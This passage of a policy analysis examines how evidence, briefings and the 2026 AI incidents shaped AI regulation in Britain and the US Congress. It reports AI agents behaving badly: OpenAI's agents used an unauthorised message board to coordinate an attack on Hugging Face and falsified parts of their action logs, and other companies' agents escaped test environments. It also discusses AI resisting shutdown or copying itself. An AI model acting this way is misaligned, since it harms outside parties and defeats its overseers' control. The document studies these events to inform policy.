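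Even good evidence often goes unused. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos, 2024) followed up 73 trials in which 30 American cities had tested changes to the messages they sent residents. The cities adopted the changes in only 27% of cases, and the strength of the results made little difference. They adopted about two-thirds of the changes to messages they were already sending before the trial, but only about one in eight when the trial had required a new message. This suggests that officials will find it easier to extend a rule they already administer to cover AI than to build a new licensing system.

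Experiments on legislators have had mixed results. In 2018 the political scientist Adam Zelizer reported that members of an American state legislature were more likely to co-sponsor a bill after a briefing on it. But *The Limits of Lobbying*, which he wrote with two colleagues, describes four later experiments in two state legislatures in which lobbying had no detectable effect. The results may differ because legislators trust some briefers more than others, though the experiments also differed in other ways.

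Lawmakers can be persuaded more by news about their voters than by news about policy. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled residents of New Mexico on a spending proposal and sent half the members of the state's House of Representatives, chosen at random, the results for their own districts. Those members voted more in line with their constituents' opinions than the others did. Campaigners might therefore achieve more by showing a lawmaker a poll of their own district than by bringing a Nobel laureate to meet them, although lawmakers are much more used to voting on state budgets than on AI.

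Officials can also misread the evidence they receive. For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville asked people at workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank how effective they thought a development programme was, showed them study results, and asked again. Participants responded more to good news than to bad news and paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were.

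The standard rule for combining an old belief with a new study shows why the uncertainty matters:

*new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × study's estimate*

*w = variance of the old estimate ÷ (variance of the old estimate + variance of the study's estimate)*

Suppose an official thinks a programme raises school enrolment by 2 percentage points, with a variance of 4, and a study finds 6 points. If the study's variance is 1, the weight on its finding, w, is 0.8, and his new estimate should be 5.2. If the study is less precise, with a variance of 16, w is 0.2 and his new estimate should be 2.8. An official who ignores uncertainty would change his estimate by about the same amount in both cases.

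If an adviser tells a minister that something terrible might happen but that nobody is sure, the minister may therefore remember the warning but not the uncertainty. The preference for good news could have the opposite effect and lead officials to discount a warning. But good news in the experiment meant that a programme worked better than expected, and nobody has tested whether the same bias applies to AI risk. The formula is also hard to use for AI risk, since no study can supply a variance for the chance of human extinction.

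### ControlAI's briefings of British lawmakers

The campaign group ControlAI has made private briefings a large part of its work. Most figures on the results come from ControlAI itself. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), Leticia García Martínez, who led many of the meetings, described briefing more than 70 politicians between late 2024 and May 2025. Roughly a third were MPs, a similar share sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

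She estimated that 80% to 85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly through occasional use of tools such as ChatGPT. This was her impression from conversations, and as a campaigner she has some reason to notice ignorance that her briefings can correct. But her estimate is consistent with the 2023 YouGov survey, in which fewer than a quarter of MPs felt they understood what AI meant for society.

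Lawmakers also had sources other than campaign groups. The House of Lords Library, which writes impartial briefings for peers, explained how autonomous systems might evade human control and called the likelihood of this uncertain. When a peer questioned the government about superintelligence in January 2026, he quoted the head of MI5, the domestic security service, on the potential risks from AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control", according to the record on Westminster Brief.

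ControlAI asks the lawmakers it meets to support a public statement that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and that Britain should regulate the most powerful systems. By December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians had joined the campaign, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Zac Goldsmith, a former environment minister, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. By the end of July 2026 the number was above 125, according to Fortune's *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026). That is at most about 9% of the roughly 1,400 members of the two Houses at Westminster, if all the supporters sit there.

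The number of lawmakers who had joined rose by about 25 in the nearly eight months between the two reports. That is slower than one might expect, given that in the same period Anthropic withheld a model from general release because of its hacking ability and OpenAI's agents attacked another company. However, the July figure came only about a week after OpenAI's disclosure, and the lawmakers who were easiest to recruit had probably joined early.

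Nobody can tell from these numbers how many lawmakers changed their minds. Those who agree to meet about AI risk may already worry about it, and ControlAI has no comparison group of similar lawmakers it did not meet.

Supporting the statement commits a lawmaker to very little. He does not have to vote against his party, say what the regulation should contain, or accept the far more demanding plan in a British policy brief from ControlAI. That plan proposes a regulator with three tiers of licences for models above set amounts of computing power, and a ban on capabilities such as unauthorised copying, escape from a controlled environment and autonomous self-improvement. Luciana Berger, the peer who leads the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed that success for her would include "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI capabilities. That goal is popular, but it could easily conflict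 with a strict licensing system.

Sponsoring a change to the law is a better test of commitment. Eleven MPs sponsored the amendment on emergency powers that came before Parliament in March 2026. Peers and members of the devolved legislatures could not sponsor it in the Commons, so the eleven should not be compared with the whole list of supporters. Still, far more lawmakers seem to have been willing to endorse regulation in general than to sponsor a particular clause.

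The government had promised binding rules before ControlAI's campaign began. Labour's 2024 manifesto committed it to regulating "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In December 2025 LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained that competing priorities had kept the government from introducing a bill, and called for one that would make the pursuit of superintelligence illegal, with AISI as the regulator. The technology department responded to the campaign that month by saying that AI was already regulated, and a minister gave the Lords much the same answer in January.

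By the end of November 2026 there was still no law on frontier models. The campaign may still have helped by giving lawmakers questions to ask ministers and showing them that colleagues in other parties shared their concern. Berger welcomed Burnham's decision in July to appoint an AI minister who attends Cabinet, but did not claim credit for it. The campaign has recruited supporters, but there is no evidence yet that it caused any government decision.

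### Closed sessions in Washington

Members of the US Congress were also receiving private briefings on AI well before the alarm of 2026. In the summer of 2023 Chuck Schumer organised briefings for all senators. The session on 11 July was the first classified briefing on AI for the whole Senate, and defence and intelligence officials explained how their agencies and foreign rivals were using the technology. Schumer held closed forums that autumn. Senators learned something from these sessions, but they passed no law on frontier models.

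The White House moved faster, and President Biden signed his order on advanced models in October 2023. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that month that Biden had met many experts and had seen fake images of himself and his dog, as well as a demonstration of voice cloning. Reed said Biden had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which the villain is a rogue AI, and that it gave the president more to worry about.

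Biden's staff had been working on the order for months, so neither the film nor any one meeting produced it. But Biden could sign an order as soon as he was persuaded, whereas a persuaded senator still needs dozens of colleagues to agree. A successor can also revoke an order just as quickly, as Trump did with this one.

Lawmakers sought private advice again in September 2026, the month Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Senator Bernie Sanders invited colleagues to learn more about the danger, Geoffrey Hinton spoke at a closed-door session, and Schumer demanded a classified briefing. Hinton is unusually well placed to address sceptical politicians because he helped invent the methods behind today's AI and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about its risks. But the lawmakers who went to listen may have been those who least needed persuading, and no law followed.

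Schumer had a practical reason to want a classified session. In June the administration had stopped its testing centre from publishing assessments of AI models, so senators outside the president's circle could not read what its experts had found. Senators in the minority cannot force the administration to share those findings.

A classified briefing can also leave a lawmaker aware of a problem but unable to discuss it in public. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be stunned and angry if they learned how the government was secretly interpreting the Patriot Act. He could not explain what he meant, and the public found out only in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about the collection of phone records.

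Other lawmakers don't read the secret material available to them. Before Congress voted to authorise the invasion of Iraq in 2002, members could read a classified assessment of about 90 pages on Iraq's weapons. The Washington Post later reported that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read beyond the five-page summary. The summary was worded more confidently than parts of the full text, which included dissents from some of the government's own experts. A Senate briefing on frontier AI models would probably have to be short too, so whoever prepared it would have to decide which doubts to leave out.

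### The AI Security Institute's letter

In Britain, private advice reached a leader ready to use it. On 29 November 2026, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the directors of the AI Security Institute, addressed a four-page letter to Andy Burnham, the prime minister. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) appeared on the institute's website the next day.

De Zoete and Burnikell believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that on the current course AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also wrote that recursive self-improvement had come much closer in recent months, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They were more confident that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be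 adequate for much more capable systems.

They drew on three years of the institute's research and on data from companies and independent researchers, according to a summary of the letter in the business magazine Inc. Russia. At Anthropic, Claude models under human supervision did most of the work on 26% of research tasks in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher was directing AI agents that did almost six eight-hour days' worth of work each day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year.

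A twelvefold increase in agent work does not mean a twelvefold increase in progress, because a researcher may throw away code that an agent spent hours writing. The companies also made many of these measurements themselves, as de Zoete and Burnikell acknowledged. Anthropic had not yet recorded a case of AI developing a new model entirely on its own.

The directors thought partial automation was dangerous too. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to leave some of the checking to other AI systems. An error that those systems miss could then affect the next generation of models. Companies also use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some, so governments could learn about new capabilities very late. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee* reported the letter's related warning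 that the signs of recursive self-improvement might appear only after the process had begun.

The letter also gave reasons to doubt that progress would speed up. Developers may run short of computing power or fresh training data, and AI systems are still poor at interpreting ambiguous results, which is a large part of research. De Zoete and Burnikell thought a substantial acceleration was possible as early as 2027 but did not claim to know when it would come.

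AISI's work on hacking was less speculative, because the institute could set AI systems a task and see whether they finished it. It had found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models since then had improved faster still, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Over a year, task length grows about 2.8-fold if it doubles every eight months and about 5.3-fold if it doubles every five. The trend suggests that a system pursuing its own goals would be harder to contain, though it does not show that a system would pursue such goals.

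### Burnham's response

Burnham published the letter on the afternoon of 30 November and discussed it with the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of House of Commons committees. He read out the letter's central judgement, including the words "highly uncertain", and so avoided the mistake that Vivalt and Coville had observed. But in his own words he called the present a "dangerous tipping point", which most listeners would take as a stronger claim than his advisers had made. He followed up with his own letter, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026).

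He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Cabinet committees are groups of ministers whose decisions bind the whole government, so this one can settle disputes between a department that wants investment from AI companies and one that wants to restrain them. He also gave more detail about his "Manchester compact" for the G20. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he wants countries to agree that people should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong, that developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and that AI should serve the public good.

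No earlier warning about catastrophic risk had led a head of government to do so much within a day. But officials could hardly have designed a Cabinet committee and an international programme between Sunday and Monday. Burnham had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on the Saturday, before the date on the letter. In October his government's Budget had put another £500 million into testing frontier models and strengthening cyber defences. Most likely AISI had been advising him for some time, and the letter put that advice into a form he could publish, which he then used to justify decisions he had largely made.

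AISI had advantages that ControlAI lacked. It tests the models itself, it sells nothing, and a prime minister who quotes it is quoting his own government. But official status does not guarantee influence. The American testing centre is also an official body, and the White House stopped it from publishing its assessments. Ministers in London had been receiving AISI's findings for three years, including while they were telling Parliament that existing regulators could cope.

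Direct access mattered as well. De Zoete already knew Downing Street because he had advised Rishi Sunak on AI before the Bletchley summit. Albert Einstein's warning to President Franklin Roosevelt also depended on a personal connection. In August 1939 Einstein signed a letter, mostly written by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt, presented it to him in person on 11 October. A government committee on uranium met ten days later, but its first grant was only $6,000. The large American programme began about two years afterwards, helped by a detailed British study that concluded a bomb was feasible. Leaders can set up a committee as soon as they are worried, but they usually want a much firmer case before they spend heavily or impose burdens on others.

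Events had also made Burnham's audience more receptive. The week before, a cyberattack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and he believed AI tools had assisted it. An attacker using AI is a different problem from an AI system escaping control, but the attack made both harder to dismiss as science fiction. Pressure had also been growing inside his party. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reported that the former Cabinet Office minister Darren Jones called for an international treaty in September, after Coxon's resignation. Burnham told the Liaison Committee that he found it "unbelievable" how quickly the issue had grown since he took office in July.

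Finally, he needed a subject for Britain's year leading the G20, and Britain has an institute that other governments respect. Sunak had similar reasons for making AI safety his subject in 2023. A prime minister also risks much less by proposing an international agreement than by imposing rules on companies whose investment he wants.

A single case is not enough to test any of these explanations. The attack and the summit help explain why Burnham acted at the end of November, and his access to AISI helps explain what he said. A prime minister who cared little about AI might well have not acted on the same four pages from AISI.

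### What Britain has only promised

Most of what Burnham announced has not happened yet, and little of it would compel an AI company to do anything.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Effect on AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet committee on AI | Announced, with Burnham as chair | None directly, though it could agree on new laws |
| New standards | AISI due to publish details before the next G20 meeting, in Miami | Voluntary |
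| Testing by AISI | Offered to companies and other countries | Voluntary |
| Manchester compact | Planned for November 2027 | G20 agreements do not bind companies in law |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Not yet passed | Binding duties for data centres and essential services, but no general licence for frontier models |

The standards may be the most useful item. According to Inc. Russia, they are to cover frontier model monitoring, openness about automated research, and risk management. Companies currently decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable, and outsiders often cannot verify that they keep to their own limits. A common standard would at least let AISI and others compare companies, even before any law required them to follow it.

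Stuart Harvey, who runs a data company, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. Parliament could do that without waiting for the G20. A company might respond by keeping its best models out of Britain, which is a much smaller market than the United States. Burnham's announcement included a bill on cybersecurity but not the frontier AI bill that Labour promised voters in 2024.

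A government can also announce a Cabinet committee and then make little use of it. In October 2019, as Britain prepared to host the COP26 climate summit, Boris Johnson's government announced a committee on climate change that he would chair. By early February 2020 it had not met, according to Claire O'Neill, whom Johnson had just removed as the summit's president. It first met in March. It is too soon to judge Burnham's committee, but the dates of its meetings and any decisions it publishes will be an early sign of whether he means to use it.

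The compact depends on other governments. The G20 normally works by consensus, and its members include China and the United States, whose president has dismissed the need for guardrails. Members can issue a declaration without the Americans, as they did in Johannesburg in 2025 when the Trump administration boycotted the summit, but a compact on frontier AI would be much less useful without the country where most of the leading developers are based. Burnham told the Liaison Committee that the world could not wait until the leaders' summit in November 2027. If the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every five months, systems will by then be able to complete tasks about five times as long as the systems that prompted his warning could.

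## Did the incidents and the attention of 2026 lead to action?

Andy Burnham announced his plans for AI four days after officials detected a cyberattack on a British government department. Alarm about AI spread through the US Congress roughly seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Politicians who had not been moved by years of warnings seem to have responded to these events. Political scientists have studied how this happens with oil spills, earthquakes and pollution.

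### Two theories of sudden attention

Thomas Birkland's 1997 book *After Disaster* is the best-known study of focusing events, the sudden and visible harms that push a problem onto the agenda. Under his definition, an event must be rare, must do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and must affect a particular place or group of people. The public and policymakers must also learn of it at almost the same moment, so officials have no time to prepare a reassuring account of it.

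Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that the political effect depended heavily on who was ready to use the event. Seismologists and engineers used earthquakes to press for prevention. Hurricanes had no comparable group of experts, so Congress talked mainly about relief. Congress had been arguing about oil-spill law for about 14 years when the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989, and it passed a law in August 1990.

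Birkland's theory predicts that an attack by AI agents would raise attention quickly and would mostly help people who already had proposals. Some groups already have proposals for AI. On 16 September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) joined Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies and many others in asking the Senate to let the government set binding safety standards. These groups face a wealthy industry that can offer its own account of the same events.

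In his 1972 essay *Up and Down with Ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs argued that public attention to most social problems follows a cycle of five stages. First, experts know about a problem but the public does not. Then something alarms people, who at first feel confident that society can solve it. Gradually they realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. They become discouraged or bored, and finally another problem takes its place. Downs added that the agencies and programmes governments create during the alarm usually outlast it.

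Downs expected problems to fade from public attention if they hurt only a minority, arose from arrangements that benefited many or powerful people, and lacked the drama to stay in the news. AI risk meets the first two conditions, because few people have yet suffered from a rogue agent, and companies, shareholders and users all gain from AI. It has enough drama to stay in the news, but would lose it in a year with few incidents. Downs expected concern about pollution to last longer than most, partly because pollution threatened nearly everyone and people could blame a small number of villains. Concern about AI risk may last for the same reasons.

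Interest in AI risk had lasted only about three months by early December 2026, and new events kept renewing it, so nobody can yet say whether Downs's cycle applies. If he was right about what survives, a government that has created a regulator or a budget by the time people lose interest will have far more to show for the alarm than one that has only made speeches.

### The incidents

The attack on Hugging Face began in a test. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they communicated through an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined the attack, according to an independent review of 26 August summarised in MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reported that OpenAI did not know for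 about a week that its own agents were responsible. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their agents had left test environments and broken into other organisations.

The attack only partly fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It was sudden and very unusual, and it suggested that worse could follow. But nobody died, and the victim was a software company that most voters had probably never heard of.

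An incident occurred in June at an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the public did not learn of it until September. However serious it was, it could not have influenced the public debate over the summer. Campaigners for compulsory incident reports can use this as an example, because legislators cannot react to an event that stays secret for three months.

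Officials detected the attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions on the night of 26 November. The department, which pays benefits to millions of people, took services offline as a precaution and confirmed two days later that someone had deliberately tried to get into its systems (Pylas, 2026, *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*). Benefits and pensions went out as normal.

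Burnham told the Liaison Committee on 30 November that AI tools appeared to have made this attack possible, but International Business Times UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) warned against treating this as a completed forensic finding. Much is still under investigation, and the government has not named the attacker or the tools. It had found no evidence that personal data was lost, though investigators were still checking. Burnham ordered an expert review of the department and a rapid assessment of cyber defences across government.

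The National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, says that recent AI-assisted attacks have exploited familiar weaknesses and given attackers no new abilities. The attacks are, however, faster, cheaper and more persistent. A government could respond sensibly by repairing old systems without ever considering whether frontier models might escape their developers' control.

### Why Congress reacted in September

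| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | Incident at the Australian portal, not yet public; members of the House introduce the FRONTIER Act, a bill on frontier models |
| About 21 July | OpenAI discloses its agents' attack |
| 28 July | AI company employees ask the US government to help make a slowdown possible |
| 26 August | Outside researchers publish their review of the attack |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic with a public warning |
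| 9 to 16 September | Members of both parties demand action; the House leaves to campaign |
| Late September | Six technology executives sign a voluntary accord with President Trump |
| 3 November | Midterm elections |
| 19 November | House members launch a caucus on AI safety |

The attack did not set off anything like the demands of September. If it alone had alarmed Congress, the surge should have come in July. The simplest explanation for the delay is the calendar, since Congress normally leaves Washington for August and returns after Labor Day, which fell on 7 September, the day before Coxon resigned. But members can post on social media and write letters during a recess, and Congress was still at work in the week of OpenAI's disclosure, when a House committee heard that the American testing centre could use more money.

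In Coxon, politicians had a named person who had given up money to say that AI might kill everyone, which a technical review could not give them. The demands for Congress to stay in session began the day after his post. That week Senator Josh Hawley also opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, which had been public knowledge since July.

Yet lawmakers mostly cited the incidents when they had to justify themselves. Ten House members, seven Democrats and three Republicans, wrote to the leaders of both parties on 15 September and relied on the August review as evidence. "OpenAI is not alone," they wrote, pointing to Anthropic and Meta. The letter was probably more persuasive because similar failures at three companies are harder to dismiss than failures at one. But OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed their main incidents by the beginning of August, so the accumulation of cases does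 not explain why the letter came in mid-September.

The approaching election gave Democrats a reason to press the issue publicly, and all 107 people who signed Sam Liccardo's letter were Democrats. The party had been preparing since at least December 2025, when Hakeem Jeffries, its leader in the House, set up a five-member commission on AI, according to Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan*. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) shows them already split in June between a compromise with Republicans and much more sweeping rules. The election also made it harder to pass a law, because members went home to campaign. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that passing an AI bill before the midterms "would be impossible".

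The most plausible account combines these explanations. The attack first alarmed people inside the industry, over a thousand of whom signed a statement within about a week of OpenAI's disclosure, although some must have been worried already. Their colleague Coxon then alarmed Congress, just as its members returned from recess and began to think about the November elections. Nobody can separate Coxon's effect from that of the end of the recess, because they fell a day apart. The British case hints that timing matters, since Parliament was sitting in November and Burnham spoke publicly about the attack on the benefits department within four days, but he was about to make an announcement on AI anyway.

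### What voters said in November

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, and says voters appeared to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI.

The evidence for a mandate comes mainly from an NBC exit poll, in which 23% of voters called the subject "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called it a "major" factor, a total of 56%. Reports differ on what the subject was. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, reported that it was data centres. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, and Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* both give the 56% for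 AI and data centres together. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that "AI data centers" were a major factor for more than half of voters. American networks have long shared their exit polling, so CBS may have been describing the same answers.

These differences matter because a question about "AI and data centers" combines two subjects. Voters could answer "crucial" because they feared for their water supply, because they feared human extinction, or because they thought AI companies were good for the country and wanted more data centres. The answers also differed by party, with 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans choosing "crucial" or "major", according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*.

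Voters could also call several issues major. Nazzaro and Frazin report that the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy all worried voters more than AI did.

A survey of 1,000 American adults in August gives a better idea of what people had in mind, because it asked them to explain their answers in their own words. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, which the researchers wrote for Talking Points Memo, reports that 65% opposed data centres in their own communities.

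| Reason given | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Harm to the environment | 28% |
| Noise and other effects on quality of life | 15% |
| General distrust of AI or the industry | 13% |
| Higher electricity and water bills | 10% |

Fear of catastrophe could appear only in the third row, where it would be mixed with complaints about jobs, privacy and billionaires. In the same survey, people who opposed data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers controlled for party and ideology. That doesn't show that data centres changed anyone's vote, because the president loudly supported them, and people who disliked him may have opposed them for that reason.

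However, opposition to data centres is connected to worry about AI. CBS found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed a local data centre, while those who expected it to help were more open to one. By Ballotpedia and CNBC's count, voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local measures, though other trackers' totals differ.

So the election gave Congress a clear reason to act on data centres and a much vaguer one to act on frontier models. A party could satisfy many of these voters by making data centres pay for their own electricity. In an AP-NORC poll from September, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast". That is closer to the worry about catastrophe, but people may want a slower pace to keep their jobs. A pollster could resolve much of this uncertainty by asking voters separately about data centres, employment and loss of control.

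### From awareness to a place on the agenda

The clearest sign that awareness outlasted the election is the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group of members with a shared interest in the subject. George Whitesides and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, launched it on 19 November, citing the Hugging Face attack and three incidents at Anthropic. According to Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (2026), the three intend to brief colleagues quickly after incidents, put them in touch with outside experts and support bills.

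Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, found it notable that seven of the 26 founding members are Republicans, given the White House's opposition to regulation. Moran is an eighth Republican. With its three chairs, the caucus has 29 members, or about 7% of the House. The members disagree about a good deal. Greg Casar wants to ban superintelligence, while Josh Gottheimer has been endorsed by Leading the Future, the funding group that wants light regulation. A caucus has no budget of its own and cannot send a bill to the floor, but it could inform members of Congress, most of whom sit on no committee that deals with AI and would otherwise hear about the next incident from the news.

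A select committee would be a bigger step, since it would have its own staff and regular hearings. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, proposed one in November to both candidates for Senate majority leader. He complained of "a perception that we haven't done anything" since the Senate's AI forums of 2023, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Chris Van Hollen, who wanted a joint committee, lost the leadership race on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who had not stated a position on the proposal. Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details, and Bernie Sanders did not endorse the idea.

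Lau and colleagues relay a report that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a select committee to protect their jurisdictions. Chairs have good reasons to do this, because jurisdiction brings them influence, publicity and donations, and they may have spent years learning the subject. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, thought that taking AI away from committees like his "makes no sense", though he hoped the parties could agree on catastrophic risk.

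House Democrats had a very similar argument in 2007, when Speaker Nancy Pelosi wanted a select committee on global warming. John Dingell, who chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee, objected, and Pelosi agreed that the new panel would have no power to write laws. It held dozens of hearings, but the major climate bill that the House passed in 2009 came through Dingell's old committee and then died in the Senate. A select committee on AI could also end up without the power to write laws. It would still be useful for gathering evidence, but campaigners who treat its creation as a victory may find that other committees handle the bills. Members will settle the matter informally before they adopt the House's rules in January, according to National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026).

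The Democrats have also promised investigations. National Law Review (2026) reports that their committee leaders have asked five frontier companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. For now the companies can decline, but from January Democratic chairs will be able to issue subpoenas. The chairs will have to divide their time between AI safety and other subjects. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) keeps a list of the inquiries lawmakers have promised, and its latest entries concern Google's dealings with schools, government surveillance and how Nvidia's chips reached China.

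The American government has added little money or staff in response to the incidents, and its testing centre's budget had not grown by November. Britain gave AISI more money after the Hugging Face attack, though it was already increasing the institute's resources.

### The bills

Several federal bills would go further than the Democrats' requests for information. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced one of the best known, the FRONTIER Act, in June, a month before the Hugging Face attack. Crowell & Moring counted 11 co-sponsors from both parties in November. This fits Birkland's account, in which an event draws attention to proposals that already exist.

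| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do | Who could stop a system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments | The commerce secretary, if a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat) | Require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems | The homeland security secretary, after certain catastrophic incidents |
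| Kennedy's kill-switch bill | John Kennedy (Republican) | Require a kill switch | The company, not the government |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Josh Hawley (Republican), Chris Murphy (Democrat) | Let victims sue over hacking by AI agents | Nobody, though the threat of lawsuits might deter companies |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new agency exists | Congress would already have imposed the pause |

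A power to stop a dangerous system helps only if somebody notices the danger in time. In July, a kill switch would have been little use for about a week because OpenAI did not know what its agents had done. Lieu's bill would also let the secretary order a shutdown only after a system had caused a catastrophic incident, and a system capable of that might also be able to resist the shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary act beforehand and would also cover models that a company uses only internally. The secretary would need good information to use that power, so the act's requirements to report incidents and submit to audits may matter more than the emergency order itself.

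Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act in November, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. Her version would require more incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. It would override only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and she was prepared to go ahead without him. The new version addresses the worries of the autumn more directly, but it may lose the Republican support that made the bill promising.

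### What was binding by December

The year's alarm had not led to any new federal law on frontier models. The closest thing to one was the accord that Trump signed in September with Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and largely about measures such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. The accord allowed for later regulation.

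A voluntary accord can still do some good. A company that has promised in front of the president to hire auditors will find it embarrassing not to, and Congress could later turn the promise into a legal duty. But a company could choose a sympathetic auditor or ignore a critical report without breaking any law. Opponents of a bill can also argue for waiting to see whether the accord works.

Trump argued in September that the government already had enough criminal and regulatory authority over AI companies. It does have some: negligent companies can face lawsuits, and his administration had already forced OpenAI to delay the full release of one model. But the main federal law against hacking punishes people who break into computers knowingly or intentionally. Nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, so it is unclear how that law would apply. Hawley and Murphy's bill is meant to deal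 with this kind of case.

Most of the legal duties are in state law. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, before any of these incidents, so it was not a response to them. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. They must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and can be fined up to $1 million for a violation.

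SB 53 might not have required a report on an attack like the one on Hugging Face. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury, and OpenAI's agents hurt nobody. Another clause covers models that deceive their developers in ways that show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The August review found that some of the agents had falsified small parts of the record of their actions, but lawyers could disagree about whether that falls under the clause. An amendment that covered any unauthorised break-in by an AI system would remove the doubt.

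New York's law on frontier models takes effect in January 2027. National Law Review expects these two states, along with Colorado, Texas and Illinois, to keep setting the standard companies must meet. Some of their laws address harms other than catastrophe. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate against workers, and Colorado has rules on automated decisions.

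### The votes a federal law would need

Democrats will control both chambers in January but not the White House, and Trump has written that he is "100% in favor of Super Intelligence". Using the majorities that Lau and colleagues reported, and assuming that every member votes and no Democrat defects, the numbers are:

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
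| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

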